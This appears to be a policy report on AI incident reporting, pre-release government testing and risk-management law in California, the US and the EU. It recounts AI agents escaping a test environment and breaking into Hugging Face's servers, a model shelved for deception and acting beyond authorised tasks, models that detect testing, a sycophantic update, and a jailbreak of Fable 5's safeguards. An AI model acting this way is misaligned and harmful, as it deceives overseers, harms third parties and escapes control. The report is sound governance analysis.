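LawAI's main proposal for California would make four kinds of event reportable as soon as they happen, even if they harm nobody. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing the developer's controls, a model attacking a computer system on its own, and an incident that damages critical infrastructure. All four are observable, so a developer would not have to judge how much the risk of a catastrophe had increased. The Hugging Face attack would have qualified as both a circumvention and a cyberattack. OpenAI would also have had to report the unauthorised internet access in late May.

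The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including internal ones and those still in training. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation, without waiting for the legislature.

The most important proposal for unlisted hazards is a catch-all clause, which would require developers to report near misses and any other incident they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. LawAI argues that this creates little legal uncertainty, because a company knows what it believes. The clause could cover a chatbot that starts encouraging delusions, which the four observable events would not cover.

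But a company's opinion is a weak test when its staff misunderstand what they are seeing. On 27 June, the people closest to the problem thought the run could continue. They might honestly have thought it had no material bearing on public safety, and a regulator would have struggled to prove otherwise. The catch-all also gives companies a reason not to write down their worries, much as SeaWorld's incident reports did. It would work better alongside a test that does not depend on opinion, such as the FDA's test of whether an event was unexpected.

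GovAI also wants developers to report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, which would have helped Hugging Face in the days before it knew who had attacked it. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures they report, and someone would check that they had done so.

LawAI and METR both want more investigation. LawAI would let the emergency office compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts to examine a developer's systems, and publish its findings. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to examine the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work. Wijk and colleagues worked by invitation, but a regulator with legal powers could choose its own questions.

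OpenAI asked California in August to require monitoring of new models during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. One executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could hold back competitors with less money, which is a fair concern. But few small companies train models above SB 53's computing threshold, and OpenAI lacked monitoring during testing in July.

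In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) focus more on making the existing law work. They want the state to receive enough information about serious incidents and to decide early how to triage reports. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to do the triage.

### How many reports would arrive

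A wider trigger could produce far more reports than an office can read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs ten million agent tasks a month and that agents get around a control in 1,000 of them. The developer's monitoring software catches 90 percent of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other tasks. The software will produce 900 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve will be real. Someone at the company or the regulator has to check them all.

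SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring developers to report very few kinds of incident. Gailmard and colleagues propose a better compromise, a mix of mandatory and voluntary reports. Dixon and Frase (2024) argue for a similar mix in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, drawing on other industries' reporting systems. Developers could also report minor events as monthly counts, with a few examples. That would show a sudden rise without making the serious cases hard to find.

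### Protection for people who report

Candid reports can also hurt the companies that write them. A good report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that all of this would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. OpenAI and Anthropic have particular reason to worry because the FTC has already demanded documents about their safety incidents. California exempted SB 53 reports from its public records law, but the exemption does not stop the state from using them against a developer.

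Aviation, by contrast, has tried collecting confidential reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after its crew misunderstood an instruction for the approach, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the mountain after making the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. NASA began running the reporting system in 1976 so that airlines would hear about each other's near misses.

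A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, removes names before it shares anything with the regulator. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices that the designers of a reporting system have to make. On almost every one, California and NASA chose differently:

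| Choice | SB 53 | NASA's aviation system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Alert the state to critical incidents | Learn from mistakes |
| Who reports, and to whom | Mainly developers, to the emergency office | Pilots, controllers and other staff, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Four categories | Any safety problem |
| How far the harm must have gone | Injury or mass damage, in three of the four categories | None needed |
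| Enforcement | Mandatory, with civil penalties | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | The state knows who the developer is | NASA removes names |
| Action afterwards | Annual public summary, with no special power to investigate | Safety alerts and a public database |

NASA's system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and analysts screen all of them, so a government can handle a large volume if it pays for the staff. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but it is hard to tell how many crashes the system has prevented because aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too. Like reports of drug side effects, voluntary reports from pilots can't show how common a problem is.

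The analogy with AI is also imperfect because a pilot risks a suspended licence, while an AI company may face lawsuits from people its product has hurt. It would be unfair to cancel their claims because the company had filed a form. A sensible safe harbour would protect a developer only from regulators' fines, and only for unintentional failures that it reported promptly. Under the aviation rule, OpenAI would have had no protection for the Hugging Face attack, but it could have gained some by reporting the alert of 27 June. The rule therefore gives a company the strongest reason to report before anyone is harmed.

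Weaker protections for developers that report incidents already exist or have been proposed. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that the AI Office could go further and treat developers that report everything as acting in good faith, and GovAI proposes testing safe harbours in a pilot scheme.

NASA's system also takes reports from individuals. The OpenAI team that saw an agent on the internet in late May had information that the company's leaders still did not grasp six weeks later. A confidential channel for engineers might have brought that information to someone who would have taken it more seriously. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but employees might not have seen a strange message board as a catastrophic risk.

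### New rules since September

Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September. It gave state officials until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, including a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the recent losses of control.

In October, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a defence official in charge of designing the reporting process. But the task force made this demand in a statement, and no statute specifies what companies must report.

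That month three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance with a much broader definition than SB 53's. As Hoefer describes it, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

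The Hugging Face attack clearly fits the definition, and the visa applications probably do. Under the guidance, developers should also preserve evidence, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. But the definition reflects the incidents of that summer. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users would not count, because no agent broke through its operator's controls.

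Australia may adopt a more open-ended reporting rule. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, without publishing the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the third recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", with misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents mentioned only as examples. The government has therefore agreed only to "consider" the duty, although The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) treats it as settled. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

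California released its recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. With the shutdown power, an official who had received a report on 30 June could have acted on it. The recommendations still need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on the legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

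## Government checks before frontier models are released

Unlike an incident report, a check before release gives officials a chance to find a fault before the model reaches the public. No American statute requires such a check for frontier models. In June 2026, however, the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two models it had just released and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of its next ones.

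### A voluntary order, then a compulsory one

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, with three parts:

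1. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models, but ten days later the government used a compulsory power.

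Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to trusted partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the danger in any detail. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

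A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter's most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never sent one this broad.

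According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a prompt that got around Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same problems. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic wanted that result, but it named the models, so others with the report could check it. The government has not published its evidence.

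Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

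### GPT-5.6 and "de facto" licensing

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the launch. Sam Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Nobody outside the process knew the criteria for approval. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public the next day.

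Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this is de facto licensing. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that no single step created a licensing regime. But after the recall of Anthropic's models, a developer could hardly treat a government "request" as optional. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

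A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. But CNBC's sources said the administration had started to dictate which organisations could use the newest models early, a choice developers used to make themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

Conner seems right about the practical effect, but the arrangement lacks most of the useful parts of licensing. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, gather evidence to meet them and challenge a refusal in court. Here the developer does not know what it has to prove. Conner would let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a transparent process.

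### What the government tests for, and what it has found

The agencies finished the framework in early August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its contents, citing sources briefed on White House meetings about the framework. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. In early November, the White House was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

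In June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. CAISI continues to run the evaluations.

These checks are not publicly known to have revealed any unlisted hazard. Officials may have found one and kept it secret, but the two public cases give little reason to think so. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. They looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and particularly for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. They found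 no universal jailbreak, but within three days of release the government had learned of a narrower one found by outsiders at Amazon. The case that led to the recall therefore involved a hazard that was already listed.

The case of GPT-5.6 is more troubling. The model's limited preview began a day before OpenAI's monitoring raised the message-board alert. The administration later cleared the broad launch, and three days after that, OpenAI's agents, some running GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face's servers. A new kind of failure was therefore developing at OpenAI throughout the government's review, and nothing published suggests that the reviewers knew.

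They may not have had much chance to find out, because the failure happened in internal tests and mostly involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, wants developers to disclose any system as capable as their best one, whatever its stage of development. But at the August briefings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing that late makes the results more relevant to the finished product, but it leaves models without government checks during the earlier months of development.

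### China's registration of public services

China's approval scheme is more predictable because the authorities publish what they test for. Since August 2023, a company has had to register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company tests the service against the standard with 31 named risks. It then sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China its safety assessment, test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. Officials review these documents and test the service themselves, and the national office makes the final decision. Apps built on a model that has passed go through a lighter procedure.

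The Cyberspace Administration's public notices list 302 registered services at the end of 2024 and more than 600 a year later. A government can therefore run a large approval scheme if it mostly checks answers to prepared questions. But even with published criteria, the reasons for a decision can be unclear. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months.

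The notices name only the services that passed, so outsiders cannot tell how many failed or whether officials ever refused one over a danger outside the 31. The catch-all entries would give officials some room to do so. But the rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so officials would not examine a Chinese counterpart of OpenAI's internal research model.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

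The clearest example of a check stopping a model for misbehaviour comes from a developer. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

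In April 2025 OpenAI launched the sycophantic update even though its expert testers felt uneasy. This time it gave up a planned launch of a major model. That was a real loss, although OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

By September, OpenAI counted deception and unauthorised actions among its known hazards, having spent the summer investigating both. It had added hazards to its list faster than any government had. The government's classified benchmark covers cyber capabilities, so a deceptive model with mediocre hacking skills could fall outside the framework. However, OpenAI also wrote the tests, set the pass mark and judged the result. There is no federal licensing law to stop another developer from seeing similar results and launching anyway.

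### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much a developer would have to show before releasing a model.

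**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, is the only one of the three that would require approval before an advanced model's release. That puts the burden of proof mainly on the developer, because a model without approval stays off the market. The regulator could refuse a model over a hazard nobody has named if weak evidence of safety is grounds for refusal. If the developer only has to pass specified tests, a model that passes would be hard to refuse, even if the examiners had other concerns.

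**The FRONTIER Act** leaves more of the burden with the government, which would have to step in to stop a model. Representative Lori Trahan introduced the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte and four other members, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from her office. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the July version allowed the government to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. That power could apply to an internal model. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

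The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that defined catastrophic risk without California's requirement that the harm come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such a definition could cover harm spread over many incidents. But it would still limit the government to hazards that threaten very large-scale harm, and a new kind of failure may look minor at first.

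**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials would depend less on what a developer chose to submit. Officials would still have to justify blocking a model, but they would have their own evidence. An evaluator at OpenAI in late June could have seen the alert about the message board, but might also have agreed with the staff that the run could continue.

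The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, without listing those actions. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could reduce the danger from hazards that nobody has identified. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### The case for licensing

The main argument for licensing is that it makes companies produce evidence before the public is exposed to their models. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for a system that requires a minimum of experiments and bases the licence at least partly on the results. Without such a rule, a company that pays for a large safety study may delay its product, give future plaintiffs evidence and help competitors that did no study. If every company must do a study before it can sell, the careful company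 is no longer at a disadvantage.

Testing models before release helps with unlisted hazards because tests, like drug trials, can turn up effects that nobody was looking for. If a frontier developer had to run agents for thousands of hours and submit the full records, those records might show behaviour that no legislator had thought to ban.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think drug approval transfers easily to AI. They point out that it is hard to say what the "product" is when several companies modify and deploy the same model, and that nobody can defend an estimate of how likely many of the harms are. They would develop evaluation methods and learn from other kinds of AI regulation before relying on approval.

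*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discusses requiring licences to deploy frontier models, and possibly to develop them. A developer might have to show good security and assess risks before training a model. The reason for starting so early is that someone might steal a model, or a company might use a dangerous one without releasing it widely. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for the second worry, and an argument against any scheme that begins only at release.

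### Feasibility, competition and foreign models

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt that regulators could make licensing work for general-purpose models. Regulators can base a car's crash test on the ways cars usually crash, but a general-purpose model is "taskless", so they do not know which failures to test for.

A check on new models alone would have missed OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, which changed a model that had been in ChatGPT for almost a year. But requiring a new licence for every update would delay urgent repairs. The regulator would have to decide which changes are substantial, and that could be hard to judge, since the people who approved OpenAI's update thought it looked like an improvement.

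Review also takes time. Guha and colleagues note that the FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. A frontier model could be out of date by the end of a review that long. The federal framework's 30 days are much easier for developers to accept, but too short to reveal a harm that builds up over months of conversation.

Guha and colleagues also worry that cheaper training will bring far more models within the criteria than an agency can examine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is more optimistic about the near term, since there are only about five frontier labs, and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But it warns that checks before release will be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.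 Both views can be right, because five labs are manageable now, but their present capabilities will probably reach many smaller developers within a few years.

Licensing could also protect the companies it regulates from competition. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new drug to market, which few start-ups can afford. Most of that goes to developing and testing the drug, though, and frontier developers already spend heavily on training. A licence would probably do little to reduce competition among the largest labs, but it could be a serious barrier for small labs if the threshold fell far enough to cover them. Secret rules are worse for competition than expensive ones. Companies that the White House did not invite to its August briefings could not find out what they would have to do, and a lab whose customers get "trusted partner" status gains an advantage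 that its rivals cannot contest.

A domestic licence also has limited reach. The federal framework excludes open models, and Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the policy adviser Joseph Hoefer told Axios, of two Chinese models: "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned that restricting access to American models could undermine the country's competitive strategy. His warning is a good argument against long delays but a weaker one against testing, because foreign competition does not make an unsafe domestic model safer.

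Even a well-funded regulator with no foreign competition would have to choose its tests. It could refuse a model that failed one, but it would have no results for failures that nobody had thought to test for. Some models can also detect signs that they are being tested, which makes a good result less reassuring. And by keeping a model from most users, a pre-release check reduces the number of people who might notice odd behavior. Guha and colleagues make this point about openness, and the Amazon researchers are a fair example.

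### Releasing a model in stages

Supporters of licensing can answer that regulators could grant approval in stages. Guha and colleagues suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and officials try out a product before broad release. California already does something similar with driverless cars, which need separate permits for testing and deployment.

Releasing a model in stages can reveal rare faults that pre-release tests miss, with far less harm than a full release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has an unknown fault that seriously harms a user once in every 10 million conversations. A pre-release test of 100,000 conversations has only about a 1 percent chance of encountering it. If a million people then have three conversations a day for 30 days, there will be 90 million conversations and about nine cases of serious harm. With 500 million people, there will be about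 4,500 cases. The limited first stage helps only if somebody recognises those nine cases and the developer cannot expand the release until it has explained them.

The first stage of a release has to include people like the later users and last long enough for slow harms to appear, which is difficult to arrange. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days and went to selected partners, who could tell the government a lot about hacking but very little about how a lonely teenager would fare after three months. A regulator would also need reports of anything serious and unexpected, because a form limited to cyberattacks would miss other harms.

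Stages offer little protection once the developer has published the model's weights, because it can no longer withdraw the model. The first stage should also begin inside the company, before any customer has access. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment, and a licence that restricted only outside users would not have stopped that test.

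## Laws that make developers look for their own risks

An official who approves models before release has to decide what to test for. Management-based regulation leaves that decision to the developer, and officials check how well the developer searched for risks in its own models.

### Why officials leave the search to firms

Most safety rules prescribe either a precaution, such as a guard on a saw, or a result, such as a maximum level of dust. Officials can write either kind only if they already know the hazard. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in 2003 that requiring firms to plan for their own risks works better where firms differ widely and officials cannot easily measure the result. Since the late 1990s, each American meat plant has had to work out where bacteria could get into its products and how to stop them, because contamination can happen at different points in a sausage factory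 than in a chicken plant.

The argument applies well to frontier AI, since a developer has its model for months before anyone else does and has the records of how the model behaved in testing. But without a legal duty to search for hazards, a developer will probably search too little. Suppose a search costs $2 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding a hazard that would otherwise do $100 million of damage, of which the developer would pay $10 million. On average the search is worth $10 million to society but only $1 million to the developer, so the developer skips it. A legal duty can change that decision, but the developer still has a reason to do the cheapest search that officials will accept.

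### Risk identification under the EU's Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies this approach to frontier models in detail. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a developer that does not sign must meet the AI Act's duties another way. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

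Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- **Weapons:** the model helps people cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

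It must also look for other systemic risks, in three steps:

1. It lists risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The chapter's examples range from major accidents and public mental health to concentration of power and "non-human welfare". The developer has to consider incidents and near misses, data from its own and similar models, and any warnings from the AI Office or its scientific panel.
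2. It analyses the nature and possible sources of each risk. The chapter offers a long, non-exhaustive list of sources, including a tendency to collude with other AI systems.
3. It keeps the risks that count as systemic. These must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

The third step can remove a real hazard. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 would have passed the first step as a risk to public mental health, and it reached enough people to count as spreading at scale. But much weaker chatbots also flatter their users, so a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and drop it. Someone else could reply that a more capable model flatters more convincingly. Under the chapter, signatories are to resolve such doubts in good faith, which gives a developer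 that wants a short list of risks wide discretion.

The requirements are also looser for risks other than the four specified ones. The developer must define measurable tiers of capability for those four, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, but may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable.

The developer then writes scenarios for each identified risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testing must be partly open-ended, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours". This explicitly requires developers to look for novel failure modes, but the requirement appears in the part of the chapter on analysing risks already identified. A tester studying cyber offence may well notice something strange and unrelated, but the chapter does not clearly require anyone to test a model with no particular risk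 in mind.

The developer reports the results to the AI Office and describes how it searched for risks. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model does something odd in 1 percent of its answers, five samples have only about a 5 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of including a case. Officials can ask for more samples, but something has to prompt them to.

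The Code already listed the hazards involved in the attack on Hugging Face. A year earlier, the chapter had named loss of control, cyber offence and collusion between AI systems, and OpenAI had signed it. OpenAI's monitoring also raised an alert, but its staff misjudged it, and a longer list of hazards would not have helped them judge it correctly.

### Monitoring and reassessment

After release, signatories must monitor the model's behavior and effects. The chapter suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and watching public forums. A developer can choose among these, but it normally has to give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it usually cannot delay publication of their findings by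 more than 30 business days. These protections matter for unlisted hazards because outsiders may test for things the developer did not think of.

A signatory must update its assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The chapter gives several examples:

- The model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, perhaps because of further training or new tools.
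- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the earlier tests were misleading.

Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed.

Under the third trigger, an incident at one company can prompt a search at another. Several developers searched after the Hugging Face attack and found incidents of their own. The first trigger depends more on the developer's judgement. If a developer deliberately changes a model enough to require an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. But a developer that misunderstands a change, as OpenAI did in April 2025, may not realise that it is material.

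### How the EU can change its lists

The AI Act lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission could therefore add a new kind of hiring software fairly easily, but a companion chatbot sold only for friendship would probably need a new area. Adding an area requires ordinary legislation, as does adding a ban. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether new areas are needed.

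The Commission can also change the computing threshold, currently 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The independent experts who led drafting of the chapter had 5 to 15 developers in mind, but warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

The AI Office can act more quickly by warning developers about a new hazard, which signatories must then consider when they list possible risks. A warning could change what they search for within weeks, although it would not oblige them to conclude that the risk is systemic. But someone at the AI Office has to spot the hazard first, and the drafters complained that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" there and wanted a dedicated foresight unit.

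### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order a developer to take a model off the market, according to 高's report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

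The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described them in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

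The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen spoke publicly about the requests in October. It is still uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out. The AI Office does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered changes to a model so far.

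The EU AI Office's staff is small for this work. Forty of its 140 employees worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chapter's drafters had called for 100. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report recommending at least 160 for general-purpose models by 2030. With 5 to 15 developers to supervise, a staff of 40 would provide roughly three to eight people per developer, which is enough to read the reports but probably not to repeat many of the tests.

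Employees may be able to help. The AI Office has launched a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the tool is only for reporting possible violations of the Act.

### California's published frameworks

SB 53 also leaves much of the search for risks to developers. Under what Singer and colleagues call a "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and the government checks their claims. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, when they use outside assessors, and how they handle risks from their internal use of models.

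| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to look for | Four specified risks and any other systemic risk | Catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it |
| Who sees the results | The AI Office gets a full report; the public may get a summary | The public gets the framework and summaries of assessments; the state emergency office also gets summaries on internal use |
| Regular review | Reports on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions | Framework every year; internal-use summaries every three months by default |
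| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

For a developer with revenue of €20 billion, the EU's maximum would be €600 million.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the Code's search for other risks. A developer could search thoroughly for catastrophic risks without ever checking whether its chatbot encourages delusions.

The summaries of internal use may be more valuable, because officials can learn from them about a model that the public has never seen. The law lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule, but under the default one a summary for April to June 2026 would have been due around the start of July. By then OpenAI staff had seen an agent reach the internet, and the break-in at Hugging Face was still more than a week away. However, the summary has to cover only the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's staff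 had decided that the tests could continue, so they may have had no such assessment to summarise.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three in each category. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, says OpenAI did not do this for any of its next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the models' safety documents neither mention the tiers nor have sections for the four categories.

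OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and given GPT-6 Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. It described the older policy as the foundation of its safety work, and the May document as an explanation of how that work fits particular laws.

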